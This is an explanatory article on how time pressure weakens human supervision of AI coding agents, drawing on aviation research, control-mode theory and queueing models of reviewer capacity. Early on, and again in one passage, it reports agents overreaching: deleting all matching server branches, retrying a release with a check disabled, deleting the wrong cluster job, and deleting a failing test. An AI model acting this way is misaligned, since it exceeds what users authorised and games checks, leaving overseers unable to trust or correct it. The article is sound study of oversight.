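# How Time Pressure Degrades Human Supervision of Autonomous AI Systems

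## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The people who use an agent remain responsible for the results, so they need to supervise it. This means setting the task, watching progress, allowing or refusing particular actions, and stopping the agent when it goes wrong. Supervision takes time, and people tend to do it badly when time is short. Engineers and psychologists have studied this problem for decades in cockpits and control rooms. Office workers now face it too when they use coding agents, which write and run software.

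AI agents work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. The software around the AI model turns the model's output into actions, and it can hold an action back until a person approves it. In a coding agent, this checkpoint is usually a permission prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action.

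A developer might have three coding agents running in three windows. The developer told the first to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a shared code base), and it now proposes to delete every branch on the company's server whose name matches a pattern. The second tried to release a new version of a program, failed a preliminary check, and proposes to retry with the check switched off. The third was told to "cancel my job" and proposes to delete the computing-cluster job whose name looks like the closest match. All three are modelled on cases in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the AI company's internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code.

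Such a request is often a single line that takes a few seconds to read, but understanding it takes longer. For the first one, the developer has to work out which branches the pattern matches, whether colleagues still use them, and whether anyone could restore them. The developer must then compare this with the original intention, which may have covered only the copies on one laptop. Next, the developer allows the command, refuses it, or refuses it with a correction, then turns to the second window and has to recall a different task. Anthropic notes that this kind of overreach is hard to catch because it resembles sensible problem-solving, carried further than the user authorised.

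A supervisor has to check a coding agent's actions as well as its code, because a command can delete data and a file read can expose a password, and the finished code may show no trace of either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but this is one of the few studies to cover both kinds of review in the same group of people.

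### Five roles

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person gives a machine goals and limits, the machine does the direct controlling, and the person watches and steps in where necessary. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the person's work into five roles, and errors can arise in each: planning, teaching (or instructing), monitoring, intervening and learning (Olson, 2000, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*).

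In planning, the supervisor decides what the machine should achieve, within what limits, and how to judge its performance. Plans fail when the supervisor overlooks something or misunderstands how the machine will respond. Olson's example is the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew entered a number they meant as a glide angle, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated it as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. People who work with coding agents still do most of the planning. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, attributes about 70% of planning decisions to the person, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

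Instructing turns the plan into input. A pilot enters headings, altitudes and routes, while a developer writes a few sentences of ordinary language and the agent fills in whatever they leave out, which gives far more room for misreading. Mistakes at this stage can also take effect long after they are made. Olson points out that navigation data entered before taxiing may not affect the aircraft until hours into the flight. Similarly, a vague instruction to an agent may do no harm until its fortieth action.

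Monitoring means comparing what the machine does with what the supervisor expected, and diagnosing any difference. People do this rather poorly. Simulator studies that Olson cites found that pilots often watched delegated tasks too little to detect problems. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was rated very or extremely demanding by 58%.

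Intervening is harder when the supervisor does not know what the machine is doing. In Olson's account of the April 1994 crash at Nagoya, a copilot accidentally engaged an Airbus A300's go-around mode. The autopilot was set to climb while the pilots were trying to land, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. A developer can stop a coding agent with a keystroke, so the main difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. The developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. A permission prompt is better suited to catching a dangerous command than a misunderstood task, because it shows one action at a time and a misunderstanding may only become visible over many actions.

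Supervisors apply what they learn from one task to the next. Among developers who had intervened because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check in when it exceeded the expected time or cost, compared with 20% of other developers. Supervision also changes with experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work an agent does between starting and stopping) compared with 5% for newer users.

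### Consent and exception

Newer and more experienced users tend to prefer different arrangements. Under management by consent, the machine may not act until a person agrees. Under management by exception, the machine acts by itself and a person steps in only when something seems wrong. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods traced management by exception to management writers of the late nineteenth century and to Frederick Taylor, who advised in 1911 that a manager should receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions.

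Sheridan listed ten levels at which a person and a machine can divide control. The middle column below paraphrases Dekker and Woods's version of the list, and the examples apply it to a coding agent.

| Level | The machine's part | A coding agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; the person does everything | No agent |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Lists every command that might fix a fault |
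| 3 | Shortens the list | Lists the best three |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Suggests a command, which the person types |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person agrees | Shows a permission prompt |
| 6 | Acts after a set interval unless the person objects | Shows a prompt with a countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Runs commands and displays each one |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Keeps a log that the person may open |
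| 9 | Acts, and reports when it decides to | Sends a message when it judges one necessary |
| 10 | Acts alone and disregards the person | Runs with no log and no means of stopping it |

Management by consent is level 5. Management by exception starts at level 6 and is most recognisable at level 7. At levels 8 and 9, the person can still step in but may learn too late that they had reason to. A single session can mix levels. For example, Claude Code with manual approval reads and searches files without asking, but asks for approval before running most commands.

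Dekker and Woods criticise the list for leaving open how a supervisor should decide when to step in. They distinguish an anomaly, where the process departs from what is expected, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is handling the process is not coping or soon will not be. A failed test during an agent's work is an anomaly. If the agent responds by deleting the test, the supervisor can conclude that it is not coping, which is an exception. Software can flag the failed test quite easily, but judging how the agent handled it is much harder to automate.

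Coding agents have been moving down the table. Manual approval was the default in Claude Code until August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the switch to auto mode for the Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions and either blocks them or lets them run, and the person hears of a problem only after repeated blocks. Sheridan's list does not quite cover this case because it assumes one supervisor and one subordinate, but from the person's side it is management by exception. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, reports that users can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut and that enterprise customers kept it as their default for the time being.

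### Time pressure and pacing

A reviewer is under time pressure when judging and responding to an agent's actions takes nearly as much time as is available, or more. Suppose an agent acts every 10 seconds and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each action. After ten minutes, the agent has taken 60 actions and the reviewer has judged 20. The other 40 would take another twenty minutes to review, and the action the reviewer has just finished judging happened almost seven minutes earlier. To keep up, the reviewer would have to judge each action in 10 seconds or skip two out of every three.

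Ten seconds is not extreme. In the sessions Anthropic analysed, each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and the company's separate autonomy study put the median turn at about 45 seconds. The samples differ, and some of those actions are file reads that need no review, but the intervals between actions are probably seconds rather than minutes.

The calculation assumes machine-paced review, in which the process continues while the person decides. In self-paced review, the process waits for the decision. If the same agent stops for approval of each action, it works for 10 seconds and waits for 30, so the 60 actions take 40 minutes instead of 10. The reviewer judges every action before it runs and can take as long as necessary.

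A permission prompt normally stops the agent until the developer responds, whereas a moving vehicle or a financial market keeps going while its supervisor decides. Developers still face time pressure from deadlines, from the work that piles up behind an unanswered prompt, and from other agents running in parallel. About 80% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed used agents to finish tasks faster, and every pause reduces that gain. Starting a second agent is the obvious way to use the waiting time. In the example above, two agents keep the reviewer busy every second and each still spends a third of its time in the queue, while with four, each agent works for only 10 seconds in every two minutes. The idle agents give the reviewer a constant reason to shorten each review, even though nothing forces a quick decision. Among the surveyed developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review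 could not keep pace with the code that agents generate.

Older research on aviation and driving, where the process is mostly machine-paced, applies best to agents under management by exception, which also keep going while the supervisor thinks. It applies less directly to a developer answering an agent's prompts, who can always take longer, though this delays the work.

### Longer tasks on one instruction

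The question has grown more pressing because agents can now do much more on a single instruction. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, added that November, reached nearly five hours. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks, most of them in software, could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

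METR explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people would, which makes them harder to supervise. At five times human speed, an agent would do five hours of expert work in one hour, and a supervisor who wanted to follow each step would have to do so five times as fast as an expert could have produced it.

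Agents have worked for shorter periods in everyday use. In January 2026, the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted only about 45 minutes, though that was nearly double the figure from three months before. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI laboratory whose internal agents work alone for up to a day. Human reviewers come in only at set points, so longer tasks involve more actions between checks. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

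Researchers have offered three explanations of why supervision fails in these conditions. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the first, which is that a shortage of time changes how people control a system, which can range from planning ahead to choosing almost at random. The second is that supervisors have limited attention and working time, so requests beyond that limit wait or go unexamined. The third is that people stop reading closely, even when they have time, because reviewing is repetitive and most requests are harmless. Claude Code users, for example, approve 93% of requests.

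Three remedies are available. The first is to have the agent ask a person before each action, which leaves every decision to a person but makes the agent wait. The second is to use automatic checks that let routine actions through and pass doubtful ones to a person. The third is to redesign displays and workloads so that each decision is quicker to understand, or to limit how many agents one person has to follow.

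## The view that time shortage changes how people control

According to the first explanation, a supervisor who runs short of time works faster and slips more often, but also attends to different things, pursues fewer goals and chooses actions in a cruder way. Erik Hollnagel proposed this in 1993 and developed it with David Woods in *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), which has a chapter on time and control.

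For example, a manager at a large American airline may be responsible for 40 to 50 departures an hour, and weather or repairs often upset the schedule. In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues report from their own observations that a manager may consider many ways to reduce delays on a quiet day, but may simply run the whole fleet an hour late on a busy day with major disruptions. The manager has then switched to a method that needs almost no information about individual flights, rather than comparing options faster and making more mistakes.

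This difference affects how much a second reviewer helps when both are hurried. If haste only added random slips, the two would usually slip on different requests, and the second would catch much of what the first missed. But if haste draws every reviewer to the same conspicuous detail, both will tend to miss the same problem.

Hollnagel and Woods treat people and machines as one unit, which they call a joint cognitive system, and study how well that unit stays in control. In a cockpit, the unit consists of both pilots, the automation and the aircraft's other technical systems. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues explained in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026) that traditional research looks at the people, the technology and the interface separately and relies on concepts such as mental workload that describe the individual operator.

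For a coding agent, the unit would be the developer, the agent and the software that displays the agent's requests. A change in any of them can improve or weaken control. If the agent starts stating in one sentence what a command will delete, the developer needs less time to understand the command and may work in a more orderly way again, without becoming more skilled or attentive. The unit can also lose control even if the agent executes every command correctly and the developer answers every prompt.

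### The control loop

Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model starts from a loop. An event changes the person's understanding of the situation, and the person acts on that understanding. The action, together with outside disturbances, produces new events, which change the understanding again. For example, the wind shifts during a landing (event), the crew realise that the approach is no longer stable (understanding), and they break off the landing and climb (action). The climb then gives them new information. A developer goes through the same loop when they see a failed test, conclude that the agent has misread a file format, tell it so, and check whether the next test passes.

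People in this loop use both feedback (responding to what has happened) and feedforward (acting on what they expect to happen). A developer who tells an agent in advance not to touch the customer database is using feedforward. Feedforward keeps the supervisor ahead of the process, but it requires prediction, which takes time.

One trip round the loop uses time in three places, and the person keeps up only if

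time to evaluate + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available.

The reviewer in the earlier example needed 30 seconds for each action of an agent that acted every 10 seconds. Suppose the reviewer spends 20 of those seconds working out what the action would do, 8 deciding and 2 responding. If the reviewer has only 10 seconds, responding still takes 2, which leaves 8 seconds for thinking that needs 28. Because only the thinking is cut short, a hurried reviewer may look as efficient as ever to an observer.

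Hollnagel and Woods later extended the model to four loops running at the same time. In Woltjer and colleagues' example of a flight, targeting sets a goal such as the destination, monitoring follows the flight path, regulating plans a change such as slowing down later, and tracking makes small speed adjustments. The loops pass goals down and feedback up. Answering permission prompts mainly occupies the lower loops, so a developer who does it all afternoon may keep up with every command without ever asking whether the agent is still doing the right task.

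### Competence and the four modes

The model separates competence, which is what people are able to do, from control, which is how they choose among those actions. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues describe two parts of competence in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*. The activity set contains the actions that a person can carry out and that make sense in the situation. The template set contains the plans, procedures, rules and rules of thumb that guide the choice. A developer's activity set might include allowing or refusing a command, opening the file it affects, asking the agent for an explanation and restoring a backup. The template set might include a release checklist and a habit of reading any command that deletes something.

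Time pressure changes how much of their competence developers use, but leaves the competence itself intact. Hollnagel regarded planning as the essence of control and divided the range from full control to none into four modes. *How to assess team performance in terms of control* (Lindbom, Bergström and Henriqson, 2012) reproduces the definitions from the 2005 book, and the table below paraphrases them.

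| Mode | Goals | Time, as the person sees it | Way of choosing | Evaluation of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Predicts consequences | Elaborate |
| Tactical | Several, within limits | Adequate | Follows plans and experience | Detailed |
| Opportunistic | One or two that compete | Just adequate | Follows habit and association | Concrete |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps irrelevant to the task | Inadequate | Random | Rudimentary |

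According to Lindbom and colleagues, people also look for less information as time runs out, and they accept the first tolerable option. They stop following procedures because they have no time to assess the situation and find the right one. An alarm or another dominant signal can then interrupt whatever they were doing, whereas someone with time would first work out its cause. They also stop predicting events and checking the results of their actions. This weakens the loop, because without those results they have less to go on when choosing the next action.

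Supervision is reactive when it is in the opportunistic or scrambled mode, where the supervisor responds to whatever has just appeared and no longer acts ahead of the agent.

Hollnagel's view of the modes seems to have changed. In 1993 he described strategic control as the ideal. By 2005, according to Lindbom and colleagues, he and Woods no longer preferred any one mode and saw moving between them as part of adapting to circumstances. Hollnagel's reason in *The Human in Control* is that designers can never specify work completely, so people have to vary what they do, and judging each performance as simply right or wrong misses this. A developer who habitually approves harmless file reads is using time sensibly. Stanton and colleagues note that opportunistic control can also be a way of exploring, since operators in an unusual situation may try one thing after another to find out what is happening.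 A mode becomes a problem when an action needs more thought than that mode provides.

### One supervisor in four modes

Suppose a developer has asked an agent to move customer records to a new database. The agent finishes copying, but the new database has 40 fewer records than the old one. The agent then asks permission to run a script called "cleanup", which deletes the old database. The cases below differ only in how much time the developer has to respond. The times are illustrative because the model does not specify any.

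The developer has a free afternoon and no other agent to watch. They open the script, see the deletion, and consider who still uses the old database and whether anyone could restore it. They compare the two record counts, find the gap, and refuse to approve the deletion until the agent has recovered the missing records. This is strategic control, in which the developer skips very little but can still make wrong predictions. Here, the developer believes that the billing team stopped using the old database last year and approves the deletion once the counts match, but one monthly report still depends on it.

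With ten minutes before a meeting, the developer works through the team's checklist for moving data. The tests pass, a backup exists and the script comes from the approved folder, so the developer approves it. In this tactical mode, the developer checks only the items on the list and skips the record counts, which are not on it. The checklist is sound but does not fit this case. The backup dates from last night and the 40 missing records arrived this morning, so the script destroys the only copy of them.

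In opportunistic control, the developer responds to what looks familiar or stands out. Three other agents are waiting, and the developer has half a minute. The name "cleanup" resembles a dozen earlier requests to remove temporary files, while a red warning on the same screen flags an outdated software package. The developer tells the agent to fix the package and approves the script without opening it. The 40 records are lost here too, but this time the developer never learned that the script deletes a database.

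The last case shows scrambled control. The company's website has gone down, colleagues are phoning and four windows show requests. The developer mostly wants the interruptions to stop, a goal unrelated to the records. They approve two requests unread, refuse "cleanup" by accident and shut down an agent that was repairing the website. Refusing "cleanup" happens to be right, but the developer does not know why and would be as likely to approve the same request a minute later.

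### How control is lost and regained

The developer who shut down the repair agent now has to notice the mistake and restart the agent while the website is still down. This is an example of a general pattern in Hollnagel's model. As Stanton and colleagues describe it, when someone already in scrambled control takes a wrong action, the goal moves further away and time is lost, so the person feels even more rushed and begins to panic. A right action brings the goal closer, so the person feels that more time is available and regains some control.

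One early decision could put two equally capable people in different modes, even if they start from the same position. Suppose a developer has 30 minutes before a deadline and 20 minutes of checking left to do. If a careless approval takes 15 minutes to undo, only 15 minutes remain for the checking. The developer then has to do each check in three-quarters of the time it needs, which makes another careless approval more likely. If the developer instead spends 5 minutes correcting a misunderstanding, and this removes 10 minutes of checking, 25 minutes remain for the other 10 minutes of checks.

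In the model, the time people believe they have matters most. Stanton and colleagues write that this belief depends on the actual time, how fast the process changes, how competent the person is, what support the organisation gives and how the interface presents the situation. An experienced operator who recognises a fault may feel unhurried when a novice with the same number of minutes feels rushed.

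The theory's focus on perceived time also helps extend it from cockpits and control rooms to self-paced review. A permission prompt stays open until the developer answers, but a deadline or several idle agents can make the developer feel short of time, and according to the model that feeling is enough to change how the developer chooses. The theory is less certain to apply here than in its original settings, because a developer who notices the hurry can stop and read.

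People who underestimate the time they have rush decisions they could have thought through, while those who overestimate it start analyses they cannot finish. Feigh and colleagues suspect that overestimating the time explains some of the poor results in their rescheduling experiment, where participants attempted a more ambitious mode than the time limit allowed. A careful reviewer makes the same mistake when they are still studying the first of ten changes as the release goes out.

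### CREAM's error estimates

Hollnagel attached numbers to the four modes in the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method, or CREAM (1998), which analysts use to estimate how likely people are to fail at a task. Bedford and Bayley (2008), in *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability*, give the probability that a single action fails in each mode:

- strategic: 0.000005 to 0.01 (1 in 200,000 to 1 in 100)
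- tactical: 0.001 to 0.1 (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10)
- opportunistic: 0.01 to 0.5 (1 in 100 to 1 in 2)
- scrambled: 0.1 to 1 (1 in 10 to certain failure)

These figures are analysts' estimates that Hollnagel offered as plausible values, not based on data from people supervising AI agents. The ranges also overlap, so an error rate alone is often not enough to identify the mode. For example, a reviewer who misjudges 5 requests in 100 could be in tactical or opportunistic control.

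Analysts who use the basic version of CREAM infer the control mode from working conditions rather than observing it. They rate nine conditions, such as the quality of the organisation and of collaboration within the crew, adjust the ratings for the way some conditions affect others, and count how many improve reliability and how many reduce it. The two counts determine the mode, which determines the interval for the probability of error. The intervals therefore reflect working conditions in general, of which time pressure is only a part. Two tasks under the same conditions also get the same interval, however much they differ, so an analyst who applied the method to coding agents would assign the same interval to approving a file read and approving the deletion of a database.

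Bedford and Bayley tested the basic version against CREAM's extended version, which gives separate probabilities for thirteen types of failure. They calculated both for all 31,104 possible combinations of conditions. On average, almost 70% of the thirteen probabilities fell inside the basic version's interval, but all thirteen did so in fewer than 1% of combinations. Bedford and Bayley concluded that the intervals are too narrow to be consistent with the rest of the method. The wide ranges above therefore still understate the uncertainty.

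Hollnagel has since abandoned the method. In a 2012 note on the web page *CREAM*, he calls it obsolete because it concentrates on how actions fail, supports the concept of "error", and covers only the human part of the system. Covering only the human part conflicts with the theory of joint cognitive systems, in which people and machines exercise control together. The Contextual Control Model has lasted better. Woltjer and colleagues still use it, and they quote Hollnagel's 2022 description of the wider approach as "still very much relevant". The model's ranking of control modes is therefore more useful than the method's numbers.

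### The missing threshold

The main theoretical objection is that the model provides labels for behaviour after the fact. In the model, people become opportunistic when time is "just adequate", but it gives no number of seconds per decision, or actions per minute, at which this happens. An engineer therefore cannot use it to work out whether one person can supervise an agent that acts every 10 seconds.

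It is also hard to tell which mode a person is in. The table above defines the modes by four variables: the number of goals, the perceived time, the way of choosing and the evaluation of outcomes. Lindbom and colleagues classed all four as unobservable, so they supplemented their video recordings with questionnaires. Feigh and colleagues looked for signs in people's use of the computer, but they could not identify the mode from measures such as the time between mouse clicks.

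Some researchers infer a person's control mode from their results, which risks circular reasoning. Rauffet, Said and colleagues, in *Cognitive Control Modes and Mental Workload*, had students keep simulated fuel tanks at a target level. They classified a student as strategic or tactical if the levels stayed within the limits, as opportunistic if the student made some errors, and as scrambled if a level had gone far outside the limits before the student stepped in. This method works for sorting performances, but it cannot show that scrambled control causes bad performance, because the researchers used bad performance to identify scrambled control.

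Defenders of the model can reply that it predicts the order in which control breaks down. As conditions worsen, people should move from strategic to tactical, then opportunistic, and finally scrambled control, and recover through the same steps in reverse. The prediction would be wrong if people regularly dropped from careful planning straight to random choice, or if they stopped using familiar procedures while still predicting distant consequences. Researchers have tested the order in experiments.

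The order implies that a developer supervising agents would first stop asking about later consequences, while still opening files and following the checklist. Next, the developer would stop following the checklist and start to base approvals on a command's name or its resemblance to earlier ones. The developer's decisions would lose all connection with the requests only in the last stage. A team could look for the early signs in its records, for instance by tracking how often reviewers open a file before approving a change to it. This evidence would be indirect, since a reviewer may also stop opening files after learning that the agent handles them well.

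The reply has two weaknesses. First, Stanton and colleagues note that the model leaves some room for a direct jump from tactical to scrambled control, and each permitted exception makes the prediction harder to refute. Second, knowing the order of the control modes doesn't tell us when a person will move from one to the next. Studies that Feigh and colleagues cite found that people who feel short of time sometimes work harder to maintain their performance, which would delay the move by an amount that varies with the person and the task. Predicting when a supervisor will fall behind requires measuring how long each decision takes and how many decisions arrive, and the Contextual Control Model doesn't provide either measurement.

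## The view that supervisors run out of capacity

The second explanation is that supervisors don't have enough time to judge every request. A developer who needs three minutes to judge each of 25 requests has 75 minutes of work and cannot finish it in an hour. On this view, supervision would fail even if the developer judged each request as well as ever.

The case rests on a limit of human attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe people as serial processors, who can switch quickly between complex problems but can solve only one at a time. Problems that need real thought form a queue. Osmani, in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, applies the same idea to coding agents and calls the developer "the slow serial component" of the system. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, if a tenth of the work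 has to pass through one person, no number of agents can make the whole job more than ten times as fast. Training or effort can raise this limit by shortening each decision, but can't remove it.

This view also supplies what the Contextual Control Model lacks, a way to calculate how much one person can supervise.

### How many agents one person can handle

Robotics researchers were the first to calculate a supervisor's capacity. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively. Fan-out depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Their simplest robot drives in the direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops.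 Its neglect time is how long it drives, and its interaction time is how long the user takes to see what happened and choose a new direction.

Suppose a coding agent works for 9 minutes before it needs the developer, who then spends 1 minute on it. The agent takes up 1 minute in every 10, or a tenth of the developer's time. In general, each agent takes up a share of IT/(IT + NT), and the fan-out is the inverse of that share:

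FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

In this case, FO = 9/1 + 1 = 10. While the first agent works for 9 minutes, the developer can spend one minute on each of nine others, then return to the first just as it stops.

With ten agents, however, the developer is busy all the time and cannot answer a colleague, reconsider the overall plan, or catch up after a request that takes two minutes instead of one. If the developer should be busy at most 70% of the time, a common rule of thumb, the limit falls to seven agents.

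A high fan-out is not always good. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, and so its fan-out, but the robot gets no more work done. Greater independence can also take more attention than it saves. A developer might write a specification so complete that an agent can work alone for an hour, but if the specification takes half an hour to write, the fan-out is only 3.

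Both times are also hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran before they arrived or got stuck. People actually left the robots alone for much shorter periods, because they saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, and because they set short goals when they did not trust the robots with long ones. A developer may likewise interrupt an agent long before it would have failed, so a test of how long an agent can work alone will tend to overestimate how many agents one person can run.

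Interaction time grows with the number of machines. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts. For a developer, these would be checking the windows to see which agent needs help, recalling what that agent was doing, working out a solution, and typing the reply. The first two take longer when there are more agents. If running ten agents stretched each interaction from 1 minute to 1.5, the limit in the example would drop from ten agents to seven, before any allowance for spare time. Better tools can counteract this. In a controlled study with 16 participants, *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that an interface for planning and tracking parallel coding agents let people run more agents at once and complete more work.

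### Waits and unnoticed problems

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each machine the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time machines spend waiting (WT). A machine may wait in a queue while the supervisor helps another one, or it may wait because the supervisor has not noticed the problem. Their version is:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 2 minutes for attention, the limit drops from ten agents to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

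That probably overstates the loss. While one agent queues, the developer is helping another, and the formula already counts those minutes as the other agent's interaction time. With four agents, the developer would be busy for only 4 minutes of each 12-minute cycle. Fewer agents would also mean shorter queues, so the wait would fall below 2 minutes. The formula is better justified for unnoticed problems, where the agent loses time that no other agent gains. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as an upper limit on how many machines a person could control, not a prediction.

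They tested the idea with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy targets at set times. The aircraft flew themselves, and the operator changed the aircraft's plans when something unexpected happened. Everyone completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13.

Cummings and Mitchell compared four levels of automation, with three people at each. At the manual level, operators worked from a table of text. At the passive level, they saw the same information as a coloured timeline. At the active level, the software also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. The highest level, called superactive, used management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed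 the action within 30 seconds.

In the busier sessions, including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The 36% drop occurred under management by exception, where the software handled arming and firing but operators still overlooked aircraft that needed help. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. Some operators forgot to fire on a target and left the aircraft circling, while others let an aircraft fly into a danger zone. Waits caused by these lapses averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue.

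People at the active level struggled most. They fixated on the busy periods the software predicted, and following a recommendation sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere in the schedule. Meanwhile they lost track of the aircraft, and several long queues built up late in the sessions.

The experiment supports the capacity view only in part. It had only three people per level. Everyone supervised exactly four aircraft, so the percentages were calculated from a formula and don't show how many aircraft it took for people to fail. A deeper difficulty is that Cummings and Mitchell identified unnoticed problems by counting the time when an aircraft needed help and the operator was not engaged in any task. Most of the waiting therefore happened while the operator seemed to be free, although some operators may have been thinking without touching the controls. A simple queue cannot explain this,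 because in a queue a free server takes the next customer at once.

*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports an experiment with 74 people in which busier operators left vehicles waiting longer through inattention. When the researchers added this relation to a simulation of the operator's work, its predictions became more accurate. A heavy workload thus seems to make operators slower to notice waiting vehicles, as well as filling their time.

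Danjou observes in *the human is the new bottleneck* that a stalled coding agent waits "instead of falling out of the sky", and its permission prompt shows the developer that it needs attention. Under management by exception, an agent that has misunderstood its task gives no such signal, so until the developer next checks on it, it keeps producing work that must be undone.

### Why waits rise so steeply

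Even a supervisor who notices every request immediately will keep agents waiting well before the working day is full. In the basic single-server queue, requests arrive at random and one person handles them in order. If ρ is the supervisor's utilisation, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is

ρ/(1 − ρ)

times the average length of a decision.

| Utilisation | Average wait, in decision lengths | Average wait if a decision takes 30 seconds |
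|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 2.3 | 70 seconds |
| 80% | 4 | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 minutes |

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per decision is busy 70% of the time at 84 requests an hour and 90% of the time at 108. That increase of less than a third makes the average wait almost four times as long, because a reviewer can only clear a backlog in spare time. If a phone call leaves six minutes of review work waiting, a reviewer who is normally busy 70% of the time will catch up in about 20 minutes, while one who is busy 90% of the time will need an hour.

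The formula assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, even when many are already waiting. It also assumes that decision times follow an exponential distribution, with many short decisions and a few long ones, and that the reviewer never speeds up, tires or skips a request. Utilisation must stay below 100%, or the queue keeps growing.

A developer with a handful of agents is better off than the formula implies, because an agent that is waiting for an answer sends no more requests. If agents work for 9 minutes on average between requests and each request needs an average of 1 minute of attention, with both times varying at random, a queue model with a fixed number of agents gives an average wait of about 1 minute for seven agents, rather than the 2.3 minutes the formula gives. Ten agents would wait about 2 minutes each, and four would wait only about 20 seconds.

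Waits are longer when decision times vary more. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models human review of AI output and multiplies the basic wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the decision times divided by their mean. This factor is 1 in the basic queue and one half if every decision takes equally long. If most prompts take a few seconds but some take many minutes, c might be 2, and waits would be 2.5 times as long as in the table.

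In one of their examples, staff take an hour on average to do a task by hand. Checking an AI draft usually takes half an hour, but errors sometimes slip through and take hours to repair, so the average is 51 minutes. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a longer wait for the AI-assisted work (42 minutes) than for the manual work (33 minutes). The AI-assisted wait becomes the shorter one only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, because staff are then busy enough for the saving in average time to matter more than the occasional long repair.

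How long a wait is acceptable depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compares the wait with the period in which someone can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the wait is longer than that, asking a person achieves nothing. In Besanson's example, a purchasing agent must get a manager's decision on any order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order after ten minutes without an answer. If each decision takes two minutes, the basic formula gives an average wait of just under five minutes at 70% utilisation and 18 minutes at 90%. Even at 70%, about one order in six would wait more than ten minutes without that limit.

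### Reviewers who check less

Most reviewers would not let a queue grow to 18 minutes. They would spend less time on each request or approve some without checking. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that this can be rational, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, a reviewer glances at each draft, estimates the probability that it contains an error, and checks it only if that probability exceeds

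θ/(κK)

where θ is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer checks fewer drafts and spends less time on the ones that remain.

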